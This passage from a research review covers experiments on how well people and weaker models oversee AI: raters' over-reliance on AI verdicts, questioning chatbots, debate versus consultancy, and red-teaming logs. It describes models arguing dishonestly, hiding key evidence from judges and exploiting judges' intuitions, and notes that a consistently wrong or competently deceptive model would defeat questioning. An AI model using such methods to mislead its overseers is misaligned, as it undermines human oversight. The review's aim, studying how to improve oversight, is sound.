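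The AI's verdict seems to do the most damage when it comes with a confidence score and reasoning. Shown alone, it lowered raters' accuracy on the AI's errors, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding the confidence score made the drop significant, and adding reasoning made it larger. The effect of the confidence score is odd, because the score was never above 62% on the sentences the AI got wrong, and the display marked such scores as low. Raters had also read several warnings that the assistant could mislead them, so evidently neither warnings nor low confidence scores are enough to stop people from relying on a verdict.

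It is less clear how far to trust the evidence-only result. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with the unassisted group, and a p-value of 0.023 for the best of nine is not strong. Raters shown only the evidence were also not significantly more accurate overall than those shown the full write-up. The finding that the full write-up made raters do worse when the AI was wrong is much better supported (p < 0.001).

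When an assistant is very accurate, raters who defer to it do better, and so do raters whose display encourages deference. If raters' accuracies stayed as they are in the table, the full write-up would give the higher average when the AI was right on more than about 74% of items. This AI was right on 87.7% of the full set.

All of these figures are group averages. The statistical analysis included a baseline for each rater, but Jain and colleagues do not report how much those baselines varied. They also could not have reliably measured how well each rater resisted the AI's errors, because an average rater saw only six or seven of those errors among the 280 most uncertain sentences.

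### Practice, or different raters?

When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool for a later round, unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, it was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the round that tested the nine displays.

The assistant no longer helped these raters. Search results and evidence made no significant difference to their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the full write-up with verdicts and confidence lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). More accurate raters have more correct judgements to give up when they follow the assistant, which was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best way of combining people and AI is a "moving target".

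This suggests that part of an earlier gain from giving raters evidence may have come from their experience. Between the two rounds, the researchers collected more ratings with evidence. Routing reached 91.3% with these evidence-assisted raters, against 89.3% with the original unassisted raters. However, the researchers had opened that experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters had practised. In the later round, routing reached 90.3% with raters who had no assistant.

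Jain and colleagues attribute the rise in unassisted accuracy to practice, including practice on similar tasks for other teams. Their data cannot rule out a change in who took part. They invited the whole pool each time, but they do not compare the same people's scores across rounds or report how those who stayed differed from those who left. For example, if a quarter of the first raters scored 52%, close to guessing, and the rest scored 82.7%, the average would be 75%. If the weaker quarter then stopped taking part, the average would rise to 82.7% without anyone improving.

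That example is extreme, and some learning is likely in a task with so many rules about what counts as accurate. If raters learned, a developer can expect new recruits to improve with time. But if weak raters left, more practice will not help much, and the developer needs to select people instead. Researchers would have to follow the same raters from one round to the next to tell the two explanations apart.

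### Questioning a model that is usually right

A rater who can talk to the assistant can do more than accept or reject its conclusion. In the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 Prolific workers answered questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot that they could question. Each person got four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. GPT-3.5 had earlier answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right, and they could not look anything up.

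They also had advice on how to question the model. They could ask about specific facts, present each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, or reset the conversation to see whether its answers changed. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that participants would do better than copying. The conversations made participants more confident in the model's original answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. The odds they gave to that answer were multiplied by about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong.

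Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) caught the error. Tossing a coin would have given the right answer about 96 times. On the questions the model got right, participants scored about 82%.

Recchia and colleagues read through all 72 conversations to see how people had escaped the error:

| What happened | Conversations |
| --- | --- |
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both | 40 |
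| The model argued for the right answer this time | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant apparently entered the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant broke the rules and used an outside source | 1 |

Good questioning therefore accounts for at most 40 of the 192 cases, or about one in five. Many of these people succeeded because GPT-3.5 contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that the same technique would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently. The successful questioners' skill suited a weak chatbot and may not carry over to current systems.

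Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They were more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong, but their overall advantage, 73% to 69%, was not significant.

#### Who did better?

After the main task, participants took tests of numeracy and reasoning. People with higher numeracy scores did slightly better with the chatbot (a correlation of 0.25), as did people with higher scores on a test of logical deduction (0.15). Performance was not linked to scores on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers or on a hard spatial puzzle. Neither numeracy nor logical deduction predicted accuracy when Recchia and colleagues included it in their regression models.

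A score out of four is a very rough measure of a person, so the true correlations could be much stronger than these numbers. But they are correlations with assisted accuracy, and numerate people may just have followed the model more consistently. Always following it would have scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues do not report a correlation for the questions the model got wrong.

#### Incentives

Recchia and colleagues told half of the participants that they would earn a £6 bonus if a model could use their questioning strategy to improve its accuracy by ten points. These participants were no more accurate than the rest. This is a weak test of financial incentives, because the bonus depended on a computer experiment weeks later and not on the participants' own answers.

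Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their sentences right. Overall accuracy did not rise significantly, with or without an assistant. The bonus helped unassisted raters a little on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% accuracy with the bonus, 61.4% without). Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain over-reliance.

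#### Copying the best questioners

Recchia and colleagues also tried to transfer participants' skill to a model. For each participant, they gave GPT-3.5 one of that person's conversations, told it to imitate the person's strategy, and tested it on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. If some people had a much better method that a model could copy, GPT-3.5 should have scored much higher with their transcripts.

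None of the transcripts raised accuracy by the ten points needed for the bonus, though the best participant's came very close, at 84.9%. That person held unusually long conversations, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that the length mattered more than the method, because a model often corrects itself when it works through a problem at greater length. Luck probably helped too, since a score on 72 questions can easily be off by several points and this was the highest of 192 such scores. The lack of a ten-point gain does not prove that the participants' methods were equally good, because GPT-3.5 may have imitated them poorly.

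### Knowing the answer already

Recchia and colleagues' result was a surprise because an influential earlier experiment had found the opposite. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions by talking to a chatbot. People working with the chatbot outperformed both people and the chatbot working alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for particular facts, so the experiment seemed to show that ordinary people could supervise a more knowledgeable system by questioning it well.

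Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and checked whether cross-examination was producing the gains. If it were, one might expect more of it in the successful conversations. On questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on factual subjects, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. The gap was wider in a replication with a stronger model, at 3.6 against 5.8. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

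Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants followed a simpler rule: answer if you know, and otherwise trust the model. The rule works surprisingly well. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers for certain, and a model is right on 70% of the questions whether or not the person knows them. The person answers the 30% and copies the model on the rest:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79

The pair scores 79%, nine points above the model, even though the person has not detected any flaws in what the model said. If the model improves to 95%, the pair scores 96.5% and the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points. The advantage disappears on questions where the person knows nothing that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues chose questions close to that situation, and the advantage disappeared.

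The message counts are weaker evidence than the arithmetic. People probably ask more when a question is hard, and they are also more likely to get hard questions wrong, so longer conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if each extra message helped. The rule also cannot explain the gains on Bowman and colleagues' other task, where participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to finish. Participants could not have known those answers in advance, and the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. Prior knowledge plus deference therefore probably explains part of the original gain, but how much is unknown.

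An evaluator who follows the rule performs better with the model's help and catches some of its errors, but only in subjects they already know. Testing them on familiar questions would therefore overstate how well they could oversee a model on unfamiliar ones.

### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues gave participants more time and access to other sources in their second study, because seven minutes with only a chatbot is a hard test. They recruited 106 freelancers through the hiring site Upwork, all of whom had completed a small trial version. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, on much the same subjects as before. For each question, participants made a first guess, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4,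 that they could research to check its answer.

The suggested questions did not help. The group that had them scored 73% and the group without them 74%, and neither did better than it would have by copying GPT-4's answers. In the first wave of recruits, participants who had the suggestions did significantly worse, but this difference disappeared in the second wave, where participants also earned $15 for every correct answer. For the twelve questions GPT-4 answered incorrectly, subject experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to point a layperson in a useful direction.

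Online research often made people more confident in a wrong answer. On average, participants trusted GPT-4's errors more after their 20 minutes of research than just after reading them. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, quotes participants' notes. One participant had found nothing that disputed the AI and decided it must be right. Another, confused by a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

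That second decision was sensible, because a person who cannot settle a question and knows that the AI is usually right should lean towards its answer. But it is a mistake to treat a failed search as confirmation. Finding no contradiction in 20 minutes is good evidence that the AI is right only if a contradiction would have been easy to find, and contradictions were not easy to find in these subjects.

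#### The spread between participants

Each person in this study answered 48 questions, so the scores also give some idea of how much individuals differed. The standard deviation was four percentage points in the group that saw only GPT-4's answers and six in the group that also had the suggestions. Chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about six points on a test of this length, so there was little sign of lasting differences in accuracy among the assisted participants.

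Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to answer the same questions with web searches and no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores had a standard deviation of twelve points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of those 106.

The AI seems to have pulled everyone towards its own score of 75%, helping people who would have done badly and perhaps holding back people who would have done very well. If so, assisted scores alone could not have identified the best researchers. But there were only ten people, Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random, and none of them did the task both with and without the AI. We don't know whether the two top scorers would have resisted GPT-4's errors or scored about 75% like the others.

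Professional experience in medicine or law did not significantly predict how much probability participants gave to the right answers, although few had such experience. Using a statistical model, Recchia and colleagues found modest differences between individuals. Where an average participant would put 75% on the right answer, someone better than about five in six others would put 80%. Differences between questions were almost three times as large as those between individuals.

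The researchers tried again to pass on the skill of the best performers. They turned screen recordings from the top two into 72 written records of searching and reading, and trained a later model, GPT-4o, on them. The trained model produced similar records for new questions, but GPT-4o was no more accurate when given these records than when it answered directly.

### Errors planted in the assistant's advice

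An assistant that is usually right makes few errors for researchers to study, but they can add some. McAleese and colleagues' contractors planted bugs in the code under review, which tests whether a reviewer can find faults. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, instead planted errors in the assistant's advice, which tests whether a rater can resist wrong advice. Their twelve participants had teaching experience and at least an undergraduate degree.

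EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos. The twelve experts watched twelve videos and rated each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. They then saw EduPanel's score and reasons for every rating, recorded how far they agreed, and could change their own score. Dong and colleagues had changed some of EduPanel's scores by two points or more, and a later check found that an expert could recognise 26 of these errors from the video. The experts knew that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

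The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, counting an error as caught when an expert clearly disagreed with it. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. They noticed larger errors more easily, catching 55% of those that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. They were somewhat better at spotting undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

Experts who missed an error usually did not adopt it. They changed about 66 of the 312 individual ratings where the advice was a planted error, and only about 11 of those changes moved towards the error. Jain and colleagues' raters had followed wrong verdicts much more readily. One likely reason for the difference is that the experts had already committed to a score. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide before showing them the advice reduced over-reliance. However,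 the experts were just as reluctant to change their ratings when EduPanel was right, and revised only 17% of those ratings. Committing to an answer first therefore seems to protect people from bad advice partly by making them reluctant to take any advice.

The planted errors were also relatively fair, because Dong and colleagues left out any that required knowledge from outside the video. Real errors can require such knowledge. In one video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. EduPanel detected the error, which all twelve experts had missed. If EduPanel had approved the narrator's claim, the experts would probably have missed that mistake too.

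#### Differences between the experts

On the scores that Dong and colleagues had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw EduPanel's advice. Eight of the twelve experts improved, and none became clearly worse. Measured against the experts' own consensus, individual errors before the advice ranged from 0.58 to 1.00 and EduPanel's was 0.85, so some experts were taking advice from a system much less accurate than they were.

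The improvement is uncertain. Nobody rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. One researcher, who had read EduPanel's comments, also made the answer key. The gain shrinks from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10 when the key comes only from the experts' unassisted scores. The experts agreed with each other more after seeing the advice. Dong and colleagues take this as independent evidence that the advice helped, but agreement would also rise if the experts moved towards the same wrong score.

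Dong and colleagues don't report how many planted errors each expert caught, which would be the most informative figure about skill with AI. With an overall catch rate of 44%, everyone could have caught a little under half, or a few people could have caught nearly all of them and the rest hardly any. Each expert faced 26 planted errors, so an individual catch rate has a standard error of about ten percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank people with similar rates, but it would easily distinguish someone who catches 20% from someone who catches 70%. Dong and colleagues have released the anonymised ratings, so other researchers could calculate each expert's rate.

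## Experiments with judges of AI debates

A debate judge can't just copy the advice, because the two advisers contradict each other. The main experiments with human judges compare debate with consultancy, where the judge has only one adviser and can copy the advice. Two of them also compare individual judges with one another, which the experiments with assisted raters rarely did.

### Hiding the text from the judge

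In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding the story under debate. They took hard reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories around 28,000 characters long and offered one right and one wrong answer to each question. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted. General knowledge helps little with a made-up story, and in 91% of debates the judge started out close to 50–50 between the two answers.

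Each debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge then gave a probability for each answer, could put questions to the debaters, and decided whether to go on. The judge's score was:

score = log₂(c) − 0.05t

Here c is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times they continued the debate. A judge who says 50% straight away scores −1, and one who is certain and right scores close to 0. In consultancy, a single expert had twice the space per round and argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

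The 19 participants, mostly students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges over 413 sessions. When people argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78% against 80%). GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than the students did, and it argued badly for wrong answers. Judges rejected a dishonest GPT-4 consultant's answer 87% of the time, but a dishonest human consultant's only 60%.

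The 84% and 74% therefore come from sessions without AI. The students stood in for future AI systems that argue well, so the figures reflect how people judge skilled advocates and are only indirect evidence about skill with AI. The comparison was also not a clean experiment, because the team added consultancy in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates, and some of the participants had changed by then. Debate's lead was still statistically significant after a correction for who was judging, but only barely (p = 0.0487).

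### How much the judges differed

The two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and every judge in the top half scored at least 90%. If every judge had the same 84% chance of being right, the probability of a particular pair getting all 36 right would be 0.84³⁶, or about 0.002. This seems like strong evidence that some people are much better judges than others.

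The evidence from this pair is weaker than it sounds, because Michael and colleagues singled them out after seeing the results. If eight equally good judges had each handled 18 debates, which would account for nearly all of the 154, each would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record. The chance that at least two of the eight had one would also be about 4%, roughly twenty times the original figure. The evidence from the top half is weaker still. Someone who is right 84% of the time has an even chance of scoring at least 90% on ten debates, so half of a group of identical judges would do so by luck.

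A statistical model in the same study gives a better idea of how much judges differ in accuracy. It treats the log-odds of a correct verdict as the sum of the setting's average, the judge's general skill, and the judge's extra skill in that setting. The accuracies below are calculated from the published variances. A "weaker" or "stronger" judge is one standard deviation below or above average.

| Setting | Sessions | Observed accuracy | Weaker judge | Average judge | Stronger judge |
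| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Debate between GPT-4 models | 87 | 78% | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 52% | 86% | 97% |

The model fixes the extra skill for human debate at zero, so the other settings could not come out as less varied than human debate. The estimates are also rough, since each setting had at most 154 sessions spread over many judges. Even so, consultancy with GPT-4 stands out, and it is the setting most like an evaluator's work with a chatbot.

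Differences in technique may explain some of that spread. In feedback sessions, participants swapped advice on handling GPT-4, such as asking for a summary of the whole story, because a model defending a wrong answer might reveal evidence against that answer. If so, a judge who had found a few such tricks would catch most of GPT-4's lies, while one who hadn't might do little better than guess. This would be real skill with AI, but like the questioning that exposed GPT-3.5's contradictions, it may not work on more capable models.

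### What the judges got wrong

Michael and colleagues read the wrong verdicts and labelled their causes, often more than one per verdict. Human debates produced only about 24 wrong verdicts, so each percentage here represents a handful of cases. In 38% of these verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge already had. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other, and in another 8% the judge changed their mind and ended the debate at once.

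The scoring rule gave judges little reason to stop so early. A judge who is 90% sure gains from another round even if it makes them only 92% sure. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges stopped because another round takes time and effort. They suggest making judges wait one more round after the opening or after a change of mind. This would help impatient judges most, so it would narrow the gap between judges without replacing or training anyone.

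Not every error was the judge's, since in 46% of the wrong verdicts the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Judges were also overconfident when they were at least 95% sure in a human debate, as they were right 88% of the time in those cases.

### Dishonest consultants and the spread between judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of hidden story but had language models do all the arguing. They made the models more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another copy of GPT-4-Turbo rated highest. Every debate ran for three rounds, so no judge could stop early. The judges were 21 paid annotators who remained after a screening of 30.

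These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so debate raised accuracy by about 28 points and consultancy by about 18. In some sessions the judges could question the debaters, and in others the same judges only read a finished transcript, but their accuracy in debate was the same either way. Skill at questioning seems to have mattered little here, although it did matter for the people who cross-examined a single chatbot.

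Khan and colleagues also plotted each judge's accuracy, which varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy. The extra variation in consultancy came from sessions with a dishonest consultant. With an honest consultant, accuracy varied about as much as in debate.

The causes of the errors suggest why. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. The verdict then depends on how suspicious and persistent the judge is, which varies from person to person. A debate relies less on these traits because the opponent has a strong incentive to produce the missing quotation. When debate judges were wrong, the most common cause, in 67% of cases, was that the honest model had chosen its quotations badly.

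In the formula for assisted accuracy, a is a judge's accuracy with an honest consultant and r is their accuracy with a dishonest one. The plots therefore suggest that people differ much more in r than in a. Suppose two judges are both right 90% of the time with honest consultants, but one is right 85% of the time with dishonest ones and the other 45%. Their overall scores in consultancy are 87.5% and 67.5%, a difference that testing them only with honest consultants would not reveal.

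Chance also widens the spread. Each judge gave about 45 verdicts, of which perhaps 11 or 12 involved a dishonest consultant and 23 were debates. The standard error is about 14 points for a judge who is right 65% of the time with dishonest consultants, and about seven points for a judge who is right in 88% of debates. Scores with dishonest consultants would therefore be about twice as scattered as debate scores even if all the judges were equally skilled, and the plots don't separate this noise from real differences. The screening probably narrowed the spread by removing some of the people who would have stood out.

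Khan and colleagues found that combining several judges' verdicts raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They added up the judges' stated confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. They leave open whether the pooling cancelled out judges' mistakes or weaknesses in particular debates.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already had views on the topic being debated. They recruited 68 people through Prolific, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They answered before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o.

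Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Because the judges answered before they got any help, the published counts also make it possible to work out a and r for each group in consultancy:

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before consultancy | 63% | 59% |
| After, when the consultant was right (a) | 86% | 82% |
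| After, when the consultant was wrong (r) | 29% | 47% |
| After consultancy, overall | 56% | 64% |
| Before debate | 64% | 62% |
| After debate | 71% | 69% |

Both groups relied too much on wrong consultants, mainstream judges much more than sceptical ones. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges kept their answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. As a result, debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by only 4.7 points among sceptics, a difference that was not significant.

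Sceptics resisted bad advice better and took good advice almost as often, but the evidence doesn't show that they are more skilled with AI. Each group had only 34 people, who averaged fewer than nine sessions in each format. Once Rahman and colleagues allowed for repeated sessions by the same person, the gap between the groups in consultancy could have been due to chance (p = 0.11), as could the difference in how much debate helped them (p = 0.13).

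Belief also differs from skill with AI, which determines whether a person can tell good advice from bad. A person's beliefs affect which claims they get wrong at the start. Two people who agree about vaccines may differ greatly in skill, and beliefs that help someone judge COVID-19 claims don't help with a question about tax law. A developer who recruited judges by belief would exclude a point of view and have no good reason to expect better verdicts. Rahman and colleagues asked how familiar each judge was with language models, which is a little closer to skill with AI, but they used the answers only as a statistical control.

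### Language models as judges of different ability

Researchers can vary a judge's capability by swapping one language model for another, which they can't do with a human judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue both sides and used four judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro. In some of the nine kinds of task, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, while in others, such as mathematics and logic problems, everyone saw the same material.

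Debate beat consultancy throughout, but whether it beat having the judge answer alone depended on the judge. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On tasks without one, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone, GPT-3.5 gained a little (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and had the same information, so it had little to learn from them.

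Khan and colleagues found a more consistent pattern when they tried several models as judges on the hidden stories. More capable judges scored higher with debate, and debate also raised their scores further above their unassisted scores, but they scored hardly any higher with consultancy. A capable judge can learn more from two conflicting arguments, but reasoning ability doesn't help much when a consultant leaves out the crucial quotation.

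#### Consensus in place of debate

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a method in which the two expert models try to settle their disagreement. The study used difficult exam questions that the two models had answered differently, with one of them right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five rounds. In collaborative resolution, the models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then read the transcript and gave the final verdict.

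The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in a check with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy with collaborative resolution is therefore almost the same as the share of questions on which the experts agree on the correct answer, whoever the judge is. Accuracy in debate is the judge's chance of picking the right answer out of two. That chance is one half for a judge who can't follow the arguments, and it rises with the judge's ability. The table shows results for the two weaker judges on two sets of questions, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts.

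| Judge | GPQA, debate | GPQA, resolution | SuperGPQA, debate | SuperGPQA, resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.9% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.0% | 65.9% | 52.0% | 64.7% |

Gemma-3-4B performed at or near chance when judging debates, but did about as well as GPT-4o-mini with collaborative resolution. On SuperGPQA, which method works better depends on the judge.

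Jiang and colleagues then added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges on each set of questions by their unassisted scores. Collaborative resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judge and lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. The losses are small, since three points is three to five questions in each set. The ranking of the judges is also uncertain, because the unassisted scores of Gemma-3-4B and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA differed by only two questions out of 126, and both were close to chance. The test also covered only one pair of experts. With the other pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, collaborative resolution won all six comparisons.

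Because this method depends so little on the judge, the judge provides little protection against errors. If the experts agree on a wrong answer, the judge almost always accepts it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are trying to be truthful, but overseers of an untrusted system can't assume that.

#### Checking a critic's claims

A judge's behaviour can matter more than its raw ability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and a critic say whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy condition, there was no critic and the proposer defended its own solution. The score gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. The researchers also used transcripts of the judge's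 correct verdicts to work out how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The judges that gained from debate kept checking when a critic was present. The other two checked less and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were conclusive. The share of problems a judge could solve alone did not predict whether it gained from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of its puzzles and gained a lot, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and did not gain significantly. The puzzles were much harder, though, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

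Among the debate experiments, this is the closest to a direct measure of skill with AI, although it describes models, not people. Its one large gap is that Elasky and colleagues found no pairing of a good critic with a judge that didn't check, so it is impossible to say how much checking matters by itself. The critics paired with gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B were no better than those judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judges had nothing to gain from them. The gain for Qwen3.5-35B also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

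### When the choice of judges decides the result

If a laboratory compared debate with collaborative resolution on the SuperGPQA questions, using some judges as able as GPT-4o-mini and others as weak as Gemma-3-4B, collaborative resolution would score 64.7% whatever the mixture. Debate would score 52.0% if all the judges were weak and 68.3% if all were strong, so it would win only if more than about 78% of them were strong. Two laboratories that recruited judges from different places could therefore run the same experiment correctly and recommend different methods.

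No experiment has shown such a reversal with people. Debate beat consultancy by ten points in all three human experiments, although the judges were debating students in one, screened annotators in another and Prolific workers in the third. That ranking seems fairly robust, provided the debaters argue competently. But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half of the time. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it believed. On tasks with a hidden article, that answer was right 88% of the time, and consultancy then gave higher accuracy than debate. Judges who defer to the consultant do much better in these cases than when half of the advice is wrong.

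The choice of judges probably affects the size of debate's advantage more than its direction. Trusting judges will do badly with dishonest consultants, which will make debate look very valuable, while suspicious and persistent judges will make it look less necessary. The difference between 15.2 and 4.7 points in Rahman and colleagues' two groups fits this pattern, though it could be due to chance. Researchers can guard against the problem by having the same judges use every method, as Khan and colleagues did, and by publishing each judge's scores along with the average.

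### From model judges to people

The experiments that deliberately vary judges' ability all use models as judges, and there are several reasons to doubt that a weak model behaves like an unskilled person. One is that people and models find different things persuasive. Khan and colleagues used model judges to rate how persuasive debaters were, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 141, Claude 2.1 scored 79 and GPT-3.5 scored −60. When human judges heard debates by Claude 2.1 and by GPT-3.5, the results were almost the same for both, despite the large gap between their scores.

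Human and model judges also make different mistakes. Khan and colleagues' human judges were underconfident in debates, while the model judges were overconfident and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Unlike a human judge, a model doesn't end a debate early because it is tired of reading. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their model judges were at a disadvantage because developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, not to weigh two opposing cases.

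A few models are also a poor sample of judges. Each of these studies used only two to five. A weaker model usually differs from a stronger one in size, training and age at the same time, whereas people in an annotation pool may differ in patience or suspicion while being equally good at the underlying questions.

Rahman and colleagues tested how closely an AI judge resembles human judges by having GPT-4o judge the same debates as their human participants. It agreed with the human verdict 67.9% of the time. This is only slightly better than the roughly 58% agreement expected between two judges who are each right about 70% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated. Giving GPT-4o each participant's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19 didn't help, as agreement in debates was then 66.1%. In separate runs, where the debaters also knew these details, the imitation judges were right 78.5%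 of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people they were imitating. A laboratory that used such judges to plan an oversight scheme would therefore overestimate how accurate its human judges would be.

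## Records of red-teaming

When three raters judge the same answer, two careful ones can outvote a careless one, so the group's average accuracy matters most. In red-teaming, one person who makes a model misbehave is enough to alert the developer to the fault, even if many others tried and failed. The outcome therefore depends heavily on a few people, especially anyone who can find faults that nobody else can.

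Suppose only one person in a hundred would think of a way to expose a particular fault. A random group of 20 people has an 18% chance of including such a person, and a random group of 300 has a 95% chance. A developer who recruits only 20 people will probably miss the fault.

Most of the evidence on red-teamers comes from logs of who attacked which model, how often, and how successfully. These logs are better evidence of how much red-teamers differ than of how an AI assistant affects each one's results, because hardly any studies have compared the same red-teamers with and without an assistant.

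### Effort and effectiveness

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 US crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies from models built by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Models were far weaker then. The workers had no AI assistant, so the results reflect unassisted skill. About 50 people, or 15% of the group, made about 80% of the 38,961 attempts. They averaged roughly 620 attempts each, while the others averaged roughly 28.

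A busy red-teamer isn't necessarily a good one. Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some workers reused a template with a few words changed. To estimate effectiveness separately, the researchers scored each conversation by its most harmful reply, using a reward model trained to recognise harm. They then fitted a statistical model of this form:

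harm score = effect of the AI model attacked + harmfulness of the worker's plan + recruitment site + worker's effectiveness + noise

A worker's effectiveness here is how far their results differ from the average after accounting for the other terms. More attempts make the estimate more precise but do not raise it. Some workers were particularly effective.

Counting the successes in a red-teaming log can mislead anyone using it to pick out good red-teamers. A person who succeeds in 2% of 620 attempts gets about 12 successes, while a person who succeeds in 20% of 28 attempts gets five or six. The count favours the first person, although the second is ten times as likely to succeed on any one attempt.

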